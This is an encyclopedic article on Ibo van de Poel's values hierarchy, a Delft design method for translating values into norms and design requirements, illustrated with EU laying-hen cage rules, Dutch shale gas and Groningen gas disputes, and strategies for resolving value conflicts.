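# Van de Poel's values hierarchy: translating values into design requirements

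## The problem the method addresses and its place at Delft

The values hierarchy is an engineering design method for turning a moral value, such as privacy or animal welfare, into requirements that a designer can build to and check. It is drawn as a diagram with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Ibo van de Poel, professor of ethics and technology at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands, proposed the method in *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013), a chapter in Michelfelder, McCarthy and Goldberg's *Philosophy and Engineering*. The hierarchy has since become a standard tool of Design for Values, the Delft name for approaches that try to build moral values into technology from the start.

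### The gap between a value and a requirement

Suppose a hospital asks a software team for a patient record system that respects privacy. The instruction gives the team nothing to program or test. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this case in 2005, and the Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) repeats it. The team might start building access controls that let only certain authorized staff open certain fields of a record. A critic might reply that privacy means control over information about oneself, so the system should by default open a record only to the patient. Both designs respect privacy in some sense, but a tester given only the word "privacy" could not say which had passed.

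Engineers routinely take this kind of step when the value is safety. Marcus Schultz-Bergin gives the example of a bridge in *Designing for Values*, a chapter of his engineering ethics textbook. Safety becomes a safety factor (the bridge must hold, say, five times its expected load), and the safety factor becomes steel construction and a certain spacing of pillars. Much of the work is done before the project begins, because committees of engineers write technical codes and standards for values like safety and compatibility, as van de Poel points out in the 2013 chapter. Other values have much less guidance of this kind. The Delft Design for Values Institute acknowledges on its *Design for Values Impact Day* (2026) page, which announces a workshop on dignity for October 2026, that researchers have "no shared understanding of what dignity means in practice", which makes any translation into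 design decisions difficult and contested.

In van de Poel's view, engineers had always brought values into their work, but *Design for values in engineering* (van de Poel, 2015) called the attention to values in current practice "implicit and unsystematic". It listed four things engineers would need to be able to do: discover which values matter for a design, translate them into engineering characteristics, choose between options that serve different values to different degrees, and verify that the finished design embodies the intended values. The values hierarchy is a tool for the second. Van de Poel still counted translation as a challenge two years after publishing the method, so he evidently did not think the hierarchy had solved the problem.

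### Value sensitive design and Design for Values

The best-known attempt to bring values into design systematically is value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues began in the field of human–computer interaction. (Van de Poel dates its beginnings to the 1980s; the approach's own website, in *About VSD*, gives the 1990s.) Its primary statement is by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*. They divide the work into three kinds of investigation, which a team repeats and combines as the design develops:

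- A conceptual investigation asks who has a stake in the technology, whether as a user or as someone whom other people's use affects, which values are at issue, and what those values mean.
- An empirical investigation studies the people concerned, with interviews, surveys, experiments or any other method of social science. It can also evaluate a finished design.
- A technical investigation looks at the technology itself, either to find out how existing mechanisms help or hinder a value or to design new mechanisms that support it.

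Their first case study concerns informed consent and browser cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. At the time, the US Federal Trade Commission reported that 59% of the websites collecting personally identifying information neither informed visitors nor asked for their consent. Friedman and her collaborators began with a conceptual analysis, using the literature on research with human subjects to break informed consent into five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then used these criteria to assess how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had developed between 1995 and 1999. Cookies had become more visible and users had more options, but by default the browsers still accepted every cookie without notifying the user, and neither explained what harm or benefit a particular cookie might bring.

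So the team redesigned the Mozilla browser. Each new cookie now appeared in a sidebar, in red if it came from a third party and in green otherwise, and clicking it opened a tool for managing that cookie. Trials during development then changed how the team understood the value. People who face too many requests for consent grow numb to them or answer by rote, so the team added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction.

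This is very close to a values hierarchy, with a value at the top, criteria under it, and browser features under those. But Friedman and colleagues present it as a case. They describe what one team did and offer an empirical check, trying the result on users. They don't explain in general how a designer gets from "comprehension" to a red entry in a sidebar, or what would make that feature a good way to express comprehension and another a bad one. A team with a different value and product can follow the same general approach, but must work out that step itself.

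The later toolbox of value sensitive design has much the same gap. In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) reproduces a list of 17 methods that Friedman and David Hendry drew up in 2019. Judging by the list, most of them help a team find out what people value or imagine how a technology will affect them. Examples include stakeholder analysis, value scenarios, semi-structured interviews and envisioning cards. "Value dams and flows" sorts features by how strongly stakeholders oppose or favour them, so someone must already have thought of the features. The closest to a translation method is a model for informed consent online, which covers only one value.

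Van de Poel uses "Design for Values" as an umbrella term for value sensitive design, value-based engineering, ethics-by-design and approaches focused on a single value, such as privacy-by-design. He writes that they all emphasize values of moral importance, aim to address them proactively, and attend to them systematically throughout the design process. They also assume that technology is never neutral and that its social effects depend on its design as well as its use.

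The word "moral" marks a difference from Friedman's starting point. Friedman and colleagues define a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life, which can include things as ordinary as morning tea. Van de Poel objects that some people consider it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender, and that this does not make discrimination valuable. He defines a value as something we have reason to value, whether or not people do value it. This matters for the hierarchy because the top level is supposed to justify everything beneath it, and a mere preference could not do that.

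Design for Values is an umbrella term and does not itself specify a procedure. Van de Poel's 2024 account divides the process into five activities: identifying stakeholders and their values, clarifying and specifying those values, dealing with conflicts, prototyping and testing, and monitoring the product in use. He introduces the values hierarchy under the second activity, because values themselves are "too general and abstract to guide the design process directly".

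### The three levels

A value, at the top of the diagram, is the most general description of what is morally worth striving for or respecting. A norm states what doing so means in a given context. The 2013 chapter defines norms broadly, as all prescriptions for action and restrictions on it, and singles out "end-norms", which name an end that the design should achieve. Some of these are open-ended objectives ("maximize safety"), some are goals with a target (a car should reach a certain maximum speed), and some are constraints that set a minimum. A design requirement, the most concrete of the three levels, is a specific and often numerical demand that somebody can check a design against.

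Van de Poel's shortest example comes from architecture. The value is beauty. One norm under it is that the building should be aesthetically pleasing, and another is that it should follow the rules of a particular tradition, such as classicism. He does not specify the design requirements that would follow from these norms. Under the classicist norm, an architect might require that the façade be symmetrical about its main entrance and that its columns stand at equal intervals, which a surveyor can check with a tape measure. "Aesthetically pleasing" is not much easier to check than "beauty", so a norm may still be a long way from anything testable.

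In Van de Poel's hierarchy, privacy stands above a rule about data storage because it is more general and supplies the reason for the rule. The hierarchy does not rank values by importance, so two values side by side at the top of a diagram have no order between them. The name can mislead because in ordinary speech a hierarchy of values is a ranking, with the most important value first. Friedman and colleagues use the phrase this way when they describe an office system in which one person's wish for privacy overrides the group's wish to know who is present.

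The hierarchy need not have exactly three levels, since each level may have sublevels, as van de Poel noted in 2013 and again in 2024. His undated slides, *Design for values*, contain a hierarchy for biofuels with sustainability at the top and justice between generations beneath it as a narrower value. Below that is the norm of keeping fuels available, followed by requirements such as renewable fuel and a reliable supply.

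Engineers will recognise the shape of van de Poel's hierarchy, since textbooks on design and decision analysis had long taught "objectives trees" and "objectives hierarchies". He acknowledges in a footnote that his diagram resembles them. His addition was mostly philosophical. He put moral values at the top of the tree and explained the links between its levels. He calls the downward step specification. In the upward step, a designer pursues a requirement for the sake of a norm and a norm for the sake of a value.

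### Publication and uptake

The chapter is on pages 253–266 of the 2013 volume, whose editors selected its papers from three conferences held between 2008 and 2010. The last was the Forum on Philosophy, Engineering and Technology, which Illinois Engineering's *New book relates philosophy to engineering practice and preparation* (2009) had announced for 9 and 10 May 2010 at the Colorado School of Mines. Van de Poel returned to related questions with his Delft colleague Peter Kroes in *Design for values and the definition, specification, and operationalization of values* (2014). Van de Poel's 2024 text, on pages 301–309 of a *Handbook of Technology Assessment*, restates the hierarchy with the same three levels.

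The method's institutional home at Delft is the Delft Design for Values Institute, a joint initiative of five of the university's eight faculties, from architecture to computer science. According to *About the DDfV Institute*, a long-term aim is for all TU Delft engineers, researchers and students to be able to design for values and account for the choices they make. Van de Poel gave the first of the institute's lunch lectures on the fundamentals of the subject, on 4 December 2018, about the values hierarchy. At the time, the institute listed "value operationalization", the passage from values to requirements, as one of its four key themes. Other Delft philosophers also teach with the diagram. Van den Hoven (2021), for example, used one in his slides with privacy at the top and measures such as pseudonymization and data clustering further down.

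The values hierarchy applies only after somebody has decided what to build. Van de Poel's standard example is housing for laying hens, where the value is animal welfare and the requirements fix the space for each bird. After the 2018 lecture, an audience member asked whether somebody who cared about animal welfare should be designing battery cages at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question of what to design is morally important, but said that his approach does not cover it.

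The institute remains active. In March 2026 it held a members' day to present new interest groups on strategic autonomy, design justice, education and the EU's AI Act. It also scheduled a research day for 1 December 2026 to introduce the second edition of its handbook and continue work on a set of value cards and a shared toolbox.

Outside the university, the City of Amsterdam tried the method on its own principles. The Responsible Sensing Lab, run by the city and the research institute AMS, invited van de Poel to an online session with about 25 participants on 3 December 2020. The Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* describes the meeting. Participants started from Tada, a manifesto of six values for the responsible digital city, and used the scan car, a vehicle that checks streets for parking violations, as the running example. Van de Poel thought the six values were a good start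 but heavily focused on data, and suggested that a given project might need others, such as sustainability. One participant proposed a living online document in which a growing number of people could record how they had translated each Tada value into norms and requirements. The Board reports a discussion and some ideas but no finished hierarchy for the scan car, so the session is better evidence that a city found the method worth learning than that the method changed a design.

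Schultz-Bergin's textbook takes the hierarchy further from its origins. It teaches just two tools of value sensitive design, stakeholder analysis and the value hierarchy, on the grounds that they are useful in nearly every design context. It cites the 2013 chapter for the hen example, but calls norms "design principles". Its main illustration, for the Google Glass headset, also has four levels: well-being, which matters for its own sake; connectivity, a value that serves well-being; principles, such as being able to store information; and requirements, such as built-in cloud storage.

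Schultz-Bergin's extra level splits the values in two, which van de Poel's sublevels already allow. The institute's report on the 2018 lecture also calls for a fourth level, but places it between value and norm, to record which understanding of the value the designers chose. The report calls it a pity that van de Poel's slides still left this out. In the hospital case, that layer would record whether privacy means restricting access to authorized staff or giving patients control, which is the whole disagreement.

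## How a hierarchy is built and justified

Van de Poel's laying-hen example is about battery cages, small wire cages set side by side and stacked in tiers. Two of the norms under animal welfare are that hens should have enough living space and nests for laying. In the Delft Design for Values Institute's account of his 2018 lecture, the living-space norm leads to requirements of at least 450 cm² of floor per hen (just under three quarters of an A4 sheet) and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area.

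These figures come from European law of the 1980s. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 88/166/EEC* (1988) applied them to new cages from 1988 and to all battery cages from 1995, along with a minimum height of 35 cm at any point and 10 cm of feed trough per bird. It did not require a nest. The European Commission later proposed 800 cm² for cages, according to Farmers Weekly's *EU improve conditions for battery hens* (1998). The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 1999/74/EC* (1999) then required nests and replaced 450 cm² with larger figures that depended on the type of housing.

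| Rule | Minimum space per hen | Nest |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 directive, battery cages | 450 cm² | Not required |
| 1999 directive, unenriched cages (banned from 2012) | 550 cm² | Not required |
| 1999 directive, enriched cages | 750 cm², of which 600 cm² usable | Required |
| 1999 directive, non-cage systems | About 1,111 cm² usable (nine hens per m²) | One for every seven hens |

The 550 cm² minimum took effect in 2003, so by the time van de Poel's chapter came out in 2013, cages with only 450 cm² per hen were already illegal on EU farms with 350 or more layers. The example still works because the value and the norm had stayed the same and only the required area had changed.

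The required area per hen also varied between countries while the 1988 directive was in force, because governments could require more than its minimum. The European Commission's *The protection of laying hens kept in various systems of rearing* (1998) lists minimums of 600 cm² in Denmark and Sweden and 480 cm² in Finland. Germany required 550 cm² for birds over two kilograms and 450 cm² for lighter ones. Belgium and the United Kingdom set the area by the number of birds in the cage: 1,000 cm² for a hen alone, 750 cm² each for two, 550 cm² each for three, and the European minimum for larger groups.

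### From value to norm to requirement

Van de Poel divides specification, the way down the hierarchy, into two steps. The first goes from a value to one or more norms. This step adds detail, but it also turns a judgment that something is good into a prescription for what someone should do about it. In *Translating values into design requirements*, he requires a norm to be both an appropriate and a sufficient response to the value.

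Suppose a cage designer proposed "keep egg production high" as a norm under animal welfare, on the grounds that sick hens lay fewer eggs. The European Commission accepted that a sudden drop in production can signal a welfare problem, but not that good production shows good welfare. Farmers usually measure production for the whole flock, while welfare concerns each bird. The proposed norm mainly serves another value, such as profit, so it fails the test of appropriateness.

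"Enough living space" passes that test but is not sufficient. The Commission reported that extra space in a barren cage does not improve welfare on its own, because hens with more room and nothing to do may become more aggressive. Hens also strongly prefer to lay in a nest and to have litter on the floor, and they prefer to rest on a perch. If that is right, the 1988 directive was an inadequate specification of animal welfare even if 450 cm² was enough space, because it had nothing about nests, perches or litter.

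The second step goes from a norm to design requirements. A requirement is more specific than its norm about where it applies, what goal it sets, and what actions or means will achieve that goal. For example, the norm "Hens should have enough living space" could apply to any hen, but the 1988 rule covers only hens in battery cages and defines "enough" as an area in square centimetres, measured horizontally and free of obstructions. To provide for laying, the 1999 directive requires a separate space with no wire mesh on the floor where it could touch the birds. Some requirements in the same directive are only slightly more specific than the norm, such as the one that enriched cages have "litter such that pecking and scratching are possible", which leaves an inspector to decide how much litter that is.

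Authors differ over what belongs on the middle level. In van de Poel's hierarchy, a norm prescribes something for a given context. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, define norms as properties or capabilities that the technology should have. Both hen directives, for example, require somebody to inspect the birds at least once a day. This rule is a norm in van de Poel's sense but not in Aizenberg and van den Hoven's, because it isn't a property of a cage. They can still include such rules lower down, since they allow design requirements to be social as well as technical.

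### Why the steps are not deductions

Someone can accept a value and still reject a requirement specified from it, because the requirement does not follow deductively from the value. A farmer can agree that animal welfare matters, and that it calls for enough living space, and still reject 450 cm² without contradicting himself. To get from "enough" to a number, somebody has to add facts about hens and then decide which of those facts count.

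The European Commission had several findings about hens and space. A hen in a normal standing position takes up between 428 and 592 cm², depending on her weight, so at 450 cm² a heavy bird doesn't have room to stand within her own share of the cage. In experiments, hens were willing to work for more space up to at least 775 cm². With 800 cm² each in a group of five, they still could not scratch their heads, shake their bodies or raise their feathers. In larger colonies, 1,000 cm² per bird allowed a wide variety of behaviour. One could base a requirement on any of these findings, depending on whether "enough" means room to stand, as much room as a hen will work for, or room for most of what hens do. More measurement would not settle that, and the Commission called the space needed for particular activities "a matter of debate".

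Several answers may be defensible at once. The German rule reflected the fact that heavier birds take up more room. The Belgian and British rules fit a different fact, which is that hens in a larger group can share space for activities that occupy little of their time. Neither rule refutes the other. (This latitude is also what makes respecification possible, as a way of resolving a conflict between values.)

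Legislators also considered trade when they set the numbers. The Commission estimated that giving each caged hen 600 cm² would raise the cost of producing an egg by 5 to 7.5%, and that 800 cm² would raise it by 10 to 15%. In one of its scenarios for 2001, eggs produced at 800 cm² lost their whole price advantage over American imports. A diagram with animal welfare at the top and a number at the bottom leaves out trade, so it can easily give the impression that the number is simply what welfare requires.

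A value does not automatically justify the norms and requirements beneath it. In his slides, Van de Poel tests adequacy by asking whether meeting the requirements would "count as an instance of respecting/addressing the relevant value(s)". The answer is a judgement, and it can change with the context. Aizenberg and van den Hoven note that norms which specify privacy well in one setting may be insufficient or irrelevant in another. They see this as a reason to draw the hierarchy, because people who disagree can then point to the step they reject and propose a different one.

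### Asking "for the sake of what?"

A designer can also start at the bottom, with a list of requirements, and ask for the sake of what each one is there. Van de Poel recommends this for reconstructing norms and values that nobody has stated, and he expects designers to move up and down the hierarchy repeatedly. "For the sake of" covers several more specific relations. Aizenberg and van den Hoven take a list of four from the 2013 chapter, and the hen case contains an example of each:

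- The lower element may be a means to the higher one. A nest is a means of letting a hen lay in a separate place.
- It may be a goal whose achievement contributes to the higher one. Enough living space is a goal of this kind, because achieving it is part of achieving welfare.
- It may enable the higher one without contributing to it directly. In the 1999 directive, enriched cages must have an aisle at least 90 cm wide between the tiers, partly to make inspection easier. The aisle does nothing for a hen by itself, but it helps someone notice that she is ill.
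- It may remove an obstacle. The same directive requires devices that shorten claws, since the claws of caged hens may grow too long and break.

Each relation invites different objections, so it matters which one is meant. If the nest is only a means, someone may suggest a better means. If the aisle is there for inspection, a farmer might ask whether cameras could replace it.

An upward link can also turn out to be false. Perches are supposed to serve welfare, and the European Commission found that a perch in a cage gives hens stronger legs. But hens from some systems built around perches arrived at slaughter with many healed fractures, because they had landed badly. Whether a perch actually serves welfare depends on where the builder puts it and whether the birds grew up with perches.

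Sometimes the question leads to a value that was missing from the diagram. Both directives require cages that prevent hens from escaping, which is at least partly for the farmer's sake. The preamble to the 1988 directive justifies common minimum standards on the grounds that they protect animals and that differing national laws could distort competition in the egg market. An accurate reconstruction of the hierarchy behind the 450 cm² requirement would therefore have two values at the top.

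After the 2018 lecture, someone asked van de Poel how to show that a value like privacy matters at all. He answered that one has to refer to other values, for instance by arguing that privacy is a precondition for moral autonomy. The justification ends either at a fundamental value for which no further argument is available or, on what philosophers call a coherence view, in a network of values that justify one another. The diagram fits the first view better because its links run in one direction, whereas in a network privacy might support autonomy and autonomy might also support privacy.

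### Conceptualization and the missing level

Specifying animal welfare requires some idea of what it is. Van de Poel calls providing that idea "conceptualization". His 2024 text repeats the definition from the 2013 chapter, which is providing "a definition, analysis or description of a value that clarifies its meaning". Conceptualization is largely independent of the context of use, so a philosopher can do it without knowing anything about poultry, whereas specification requires knowledge of the particular context it applies to.

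Van de Poel's example is an e-health app that has to respect privacy. One conception treats privacy as secrecy, so information about a person is private if other people do not have it. The app should then collect as little personal data as it can, store it anonymously where possible, and delete it after a while. A second conception treats privacy as control over what one shares, with whom and for what purpose. The app then needs an interface where users can make and revise these decisions, and a database that records them. A designer who thought of privacy as secrecy would rather not have this database, because it also stores information about users. The third conception is Helen Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, which holds that data should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. For example, most people think it appropriate for their doctor to have their medical data but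 would object to their employer having it. The designers must then establish such norms beforehand and build the app to regulate the flow of data accordingly.

These are three different products, and designers choose between them before specifying the first norm. In the Delft Design for Values Institute's 2018 post, the philosopher Ilse Oosterlaken wanted to record this choice on a fourth level. The post can be attributed to her because its writer refers to *Technology and Human Development* (2015) as her own book. She thought the 2013 chapter had undervalued conceptualization and was pleased that the lecture gave it so much attention. She also wondered whether conceptualizing animal welfare differently would have led to different norms for hens, but said that this was outside her expertise.

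The European Commission's review suggests that a different definition of animal welfare would have led to different norms. Its scientific working group considered several definitions from the previous thirty years and adopted one under which an animal's welfare is good when it copes successfully with its environment. A hen that cannot nest, scratch or dust-bathe has poor welfare by this definition, so nests and litter become norms. If the group had equated welfare with freedom from disease and injury, battery cages would have had real advantages, because caged birds are separated from their manure, rarely have internal parasites and show little cannibalism. Weak bones would still have counted against the cage, but the case for a dust bath would have been much harder to make.

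Van de Poel already distinguished conceptualization from specification in 2013, and in 2024 he wrote that specification usually assumes a certain conception of the value. He also points out that the norm of following classicism in architecture rests on a particular conception of beauty. But he gives conceptions no level of their own in the diagram. Oosterlaken's complaint is therefore more about the diagram than the theory, and van de Poel could accept it by changing only the diagram.

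The drawing still matters, because conceptions and norms are easy to confuse. In his 2024 text, Van de Poel treats secrecy and control through informed consent as rival conceptions of privacy. In his undated slides, secrecy and informed consent are ways in which privacy "can be specified". Aizenberg and van den Hoven place informed consent and confidentiality side by side as norms under privacy, with an opt-in and homomorphic encryption (computing on data that stays encrypted) as the requirements below. A team using that diagram could adopt both norms without noticing that they come from different conceptions of privacy. With a separate level for conceptions, the team would at least have to write down which one it had chosen.

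One extra level might not be enough, though. *Design for values and conceptual engineering* (Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven, 2023) gives a hierarchy for autonomous weapons in which the value is responsibility and the norm is that a human should have control, but "control" is ambiguous. The philosopher Robert Sparrow takes it to require that a person can causally influence the outcome, which rules out a weapon that acts on its own. Johannes Himmelreich takes it to require that the outcome tracks a person's decisions, meaning that in all relevantly similar situations it would happen if she gave a certain order and would not happen otherwise. An autonomous weapon could in principle meet that requirement. The same value and norm can therefore either prohibit a weapon or permit it, and a level for conceptions between value and norm would not record the difference.

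Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven also complain that Design for Values has no general method for deciding which conception to use. They suggest asking what purpose a concept serves, whether it ought to serve that purpose, and which conception would serve it best in the new context. Their test case is a social network that should respect its users' freedom. The network should interfere as little as possible if freedom is the absence of obstacles, but should help users pursue the goals that matter to them if freedom is self-determination. They assume that the purpose of calling somebody free is to indicate that she stands in a desirable relation to the powerful. A company that could interfere with its users at will, but happens not to, might satisfy either of these conceptions. They therefore choose a third, freedom as non-domination, on which people are unfree whenever someone has that power over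 them.

This argument depends mostly on an assumed purpose for the concept of freedom, which Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven acknowledge they have not argued for. Someone who assumed a different purpose could follow the same procedure and arrive at a different network. Unlike the three-level diagram, the procedure does require a team to state that purpose.

### Whether to design the cage at all

Claw-shortening devices are a strange requirement for the sake of hens, since life in a cage makes them necessary. They bring back the 2018 audience's question of whether anyone who cares about hens should design battery cages. Van de Poel was right that his method does not cover this question, because specification is always for a context, and here the cage is part of the context before anyone writes the first norm.

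Still, the method can lead a designer to the question even if it cannot settle it. The European Commission concluded that hens cannot perch, nest, peck, scratch and dust-bathe in a cage with 450 cm² per bird. If a designer includes those behaviours among the norms, as the test of sufficiency seems to require, no list of requirements for such a cage is adequate, and the designer must give up either a norm or the cage. In 1998 the Commission thought it too early to ban battery cages, because the alternatives had unsolved problems. A year later the Council of the European Union decided to ban unenriched cages from 2012, but still allowed cages with a nest, litter and perches. A designer cannot use the hierarchy to determine which of these decisions was right. Nor does it help someone who believes that keeping hens in cages is wrong however well the cages are equipped, since that person objects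 to the project and not to any requirement in it.

Other design methods start earlier. *An approach for designing a sustainable table egg production system* (2008) describes a Dutch project carried out when large farms still kept about 40% of the country's laying hens in battery cages. The researchers did not expect existing non-cage systems to be a viable alternative for those farms. They began with the needs of the hen, the farmer and the citizen, and designed two new housing systems.

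## Disagreement and conflict between values

Van de Poel lists four things that people who accept a project may still disagree about: whether a value is relevant to the design, how important it is compared with other values, which conception of it is best, and how to specify it for the task at hand. In the design of a car, for example, one stakeholder may see no reason to consider sustainability, while another accepts it but puts safety first. A third may think sustainability covers the conditions in the mines that supply the metal, and a fourth may only want a stricter limit on fuel consumption.

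If each side draws its own values hierarchy, comparing the diagrams can show where they disagree. A value whose relevance is disputed appears in only one diagram. A dispute about specification shows up as different norms or requirements under the same value. Disputes about conceptions are harder to spot because conceptions have no level of their own in the hierarchy. Disputes about importance don't show up at all, so two people who want different cars could draw identical diagrams.

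### Shale gas: shared values, different demands

In 2008 the British company Cuadrilla Resources applied to explore for shale gas in the Dutch province of Noord-Brabant. Companies extract this gas by fracking, which cracks deep rock with water and chemicals under high pressure. Two municipalities cooperated at first, but local opposition grew into a national movement. In 2011 the movement gained strength from an earthquake near Blackpool, England, which fracking may have caused, and from the film *Gasland*, which showed flames coming out of a tap. The government declared a moratorium that October. Two years later, three engineering firms concluded that the risks were manageable. Critics doubted the firms' independence and complained that nobody had asked whether the country needed shale gas.

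In *Contested Technologies and Design for Values*, Dignum, Correljé and colleagues (2015) analysed documents on shale gas from the government, industry, campaign groups and the Dutch Energy Council, which advises the government. The documents dated from May 2010 to November 2013, and the researchers followed up their references until the arguments began to repeat. They collected 97 arguments, 41 for and 56 against. Most were at the level of norms, so the researchers worked upwards to identify the values behind each one. To check their answers, they asked workshop participants from industry, campaign groups, research and policy to match a condensed list of 47 arguments with values. On average, the participants chose at least one similar value for 38 of them.

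The result was two hierarchies. One contained substantive values, which concern the technology and its effects. The three aims of Dutch energy policy (sustainability, security of supply and affordability) were at the top, above six narrower values such as health and safety, welfare, and environmental friendliness. The other contained three procedural values (distributive justice, procedural justice and accountability), which concern how the decision is made.

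Dignum and colleagues found each of these values on both sides of the debate. They concluded that the dispute was an intra-value conflict, meaning a disagreement over what a shared value requires rather than a clash between values. They compare this to John Rawls's distinction between the concept of justice, which almost everybody endorses, and the many rival conceptions of it. Agreement on values can therefore be "a fake consensus" that hides conflict over norms.

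Three pairs of arguments from their list show how the two sides used the same value:

| Value | For shale gas | Against shale gas |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental friendliness | It can cut CO₂ emissions cheaply and fairly quickly | It is a fossil fuel and cannot be sustainable |
| Distributive justice | Landowners should share in the profits | Compensating landowners is bribery |
| Health and safety | Drilling very deep reduces the risk to groundwater | Chemicals could rise to the surface, especially around faults |

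The first two pairs fit the diagnosis well. The third is mostly a disagreement about geology, and people who share the same conception of safety could still have it. A values hierarchy doesn't include factual claims, so a team that relies on it might try to settle a geological question by discussing values.

The evidence that both sides shared all the values is also weak in places. Only one of the 41 arguments in favour is labelled "procedural justice", which Dignum and colleagues define in terms of transparency, honesty and timely information. That argument is that mining regulations will keep drilling safe, which has little to do with any of those things. Values can also conflict even when both sides share them. Fifteen of the arguments in favour appeal to welfare, and one of these is that sustainable energy is expensive and shale gas would be cheaper. Someone who argues this way may understand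 sustainability as an opponent does but care less about it. The study shows that a hierarchy can reveal disagreements that a list of values would miss, but not that the Dutch agreed on how much each value mattered.

### Groningen: trust without measures

The Dutch government eventually prohibited shale gas extraction, so researchers studying it had no working system whose design they could examine. In *A values-based approach to energy controversies*, Mouter, de Geest and Doorn (2018) studied a system that did exist, the Groningen gas field, which is the largest in Western Europe and had operated since 1963. By 2013 it had earned the Dutch state €265 billion, but extraction also caused earthquakes. One of magnitude 3.6 near the village of Huizinge in August 2012 led to over 8,300 damage claims, compared with about 1,100 in all the years before. The Dutch Safety Board found in 2015 that decisions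 about extraction had not taken residents' safety into account until 2013, and the responsible minister apologised.

The researchers built their hierarchies both from the top down and from the bottom up. For the top-down part, they took 25 candidate values from ten academic papers and looked for them in 299 newspaper articles and three parliamentary debates. For the bottom-up part, they collected the norms and design requirements in the same texts, sorted these into 64 categories and asked which values each category served. They then interviewed nine people, including a resident, local officials and an employee of NAM, the company that extracted the gas.

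Safety was the dominant value, and more than 40 of the 64 categories related to it. The most common norms concerned production levels and the strengthening and repair of buildings. Until 2015, however, there was hardly any discussion of how much risk was acceptable. That year a government committee recommended that a person's yearly risk of dying should be no more than 1 in 100,000 in new buildings and 1 in 10,000 in existing ones. Mouter and colleagues suggest that value sensitive design might have prompted this discussion sooner. That is plausible, since anyone who asks what a production limit is for will soon have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

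Most of the other critical values belonged to procedural justice. Trust and honesty were among the values newspapers and politicians mentioned most, but the researchers found almost no norms or measures for either and concluded that these values had not become concrete policies. That conclusion may be too strong, because one measure can serve several values. Residents doubted the government's honesty partly because it said safety came first but did not cut production substantially. A large cut would have served honesty and trust as well as safety, but if a researcher lists it only under safety, the diagram will show nothing under the other two.

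The government also tried to restore trust by setting up a "Dialogue Table" where officials, residents, companies and campaign groups could talk. Participants were not allowed to tell outsiders what positions others had taken. This rule was meant to build trust among the participants, but it made people outside the room more suspicious. Mouter and colleagues think that checking the rule against all the procedural values would probably have led to a better one, perhaps with public meetings about interim results, but nobody tried this. Neither Mouter's team nor Dignum's designed anything, so the two studies are evidence that researchers can reconstruct a hierarchy from a public dispute, but they don't test whether doing so helps to settle the dispute.

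The Groningen study shows how easily researchers can miss a value. Researchers identified clarity, for instance about compensation and future production limits, only through the norms; it was not among the 25 values in the academic papers. Geographical equity, meaning that people in Groningen should be treated like people in the rest of the country, appeared in only a few newspaper articles, but interviewees generally described it as a core value. One resident complained that the region had received only 1% of the benefits. Coders also agreed less about values than about norms, which is awkward for a method in which values are supposed to justify everything else.

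### Conflicts between two values

A designer can face a conflict of values even if nobody disagrees with her. Van de Poel's example is a car that should be both safe and sustainable. A lighter car uses less energy but is harder to fit with airbags and anti-lock brakes. In a values hierarchy, the conflict appears at the bottom level, where no available design can both meet the weight limit and include all the required safety equipment.

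Van de Poel groups the ways of dealing with conflicts between values into four strategies: optimizing, satisficing, respecification and innovation. In slides on the website of KNVI, the Dutch association of information professionals, he nicknames them "Only the best", "Good enough", "Think again" and "Try harder".

Optimizing means putting the values on a common scale and choosing the design with the best total, as in cost–benefit analysis. For the car, somebody would have to decide how much fuel is worth how many injuries. Ranking the designs on each value and then combining the rankings would avoid that decision, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no general rule can combine rankings of three or more options into one while meeting a few modest conditions. These include that no single ranking always decides the result and that the order of two options does not depend on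 a third. Arrow was thinking of voters' rankings, but the theorem applies equally to rankings based on values.

Satisficing means setting a minimum for each value and accepting any design that meets them all. This suits the hierarchy because many design requirements are already minimums, like the floor area per hen. But a designer comparing cars may find that several meet every minimum, or that none do. She must also reject a car that falls just short on safety, however little fuel it uses. Setting the minimums still requires weighing the values, because whoever sets them decides how much safety to give up for lower fuel use.

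Respecification is the strategy most closely tied to the hierarchy, because a value can be translated into more than one set of norms. The designer returns to the value and looks for another adequate specification that removes the conflict. For example, she might specify safety as protecting everyone on the road, not only the car's occupants. A lighter car does less damage to whatever it hits, so this specification removes some of the conflict. The risk is that she chooses it because it is convenient, and a passenger in the lighter car might not find it adequate.

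Innovation means finding a new design that avoids the conflict. Van de Poel's favourite example is the Oosterschelde, an estuary in the southwestern Netherlands. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, the government planned to close the estuary with a dam. Fishermen and environmental groups objected because the dam would have destroyed the saltwater ecosystem, and an alternative proposal was to raise the surrounding dikes. In 1972, students from Delft and Wageningen proposed a barrier that would normally stay open and close only when a flood threatened. The Netherlands eventually built one. According to the Amsterdam Economic Board, van de Poel concluded that designers should not avoid conflicting demands, because these can lead to new kinds of product.

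The dam would still have been safer than the barrier, and higher dikes would have been better for the ecosystem. The barrier came second on both values, but so would one that was hardly safer than the dikes and nearly as harmful as the dam. The actual barrier was a good solution because it was safe enough and preserved enough of the ecosystem. The students had added a better option, but somebody again had to judge whether it met the minimum for each value.

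### Whose values count

A hierarchy can show designers which values conflict and where they might look for alternatives, but not how much weight to give each value. Critics of value sensitive design have long asked where those weights should come from. In 2011 the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued that the approach lacks a normative basis. Designers who build what stakeholders value are assuming, without argument, that it is valuable, she wrote, and without an ethical theory they have no principled way to make trade-offs. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* lists both problems among the approach's most prominent challenges. In 2026, *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* raised the first again, describing the approach as poorly equipped to distinguish "defensible ethical values from user preferences".

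The first part of this objection is weaker against the Delft version, in which a value is something we have reason to value, but the objection about trade-offs is just as strong. According to Delft Design for Values' *What is Design for Values?*, stakeholders' values must be morally acceptable. Van de Poel does not want designers or their clients to judge this alone, and suggests collective moral deliberation. But people who deliberate also need reasons for accepting one value and rejecting another, and he does not say which reasons should count.

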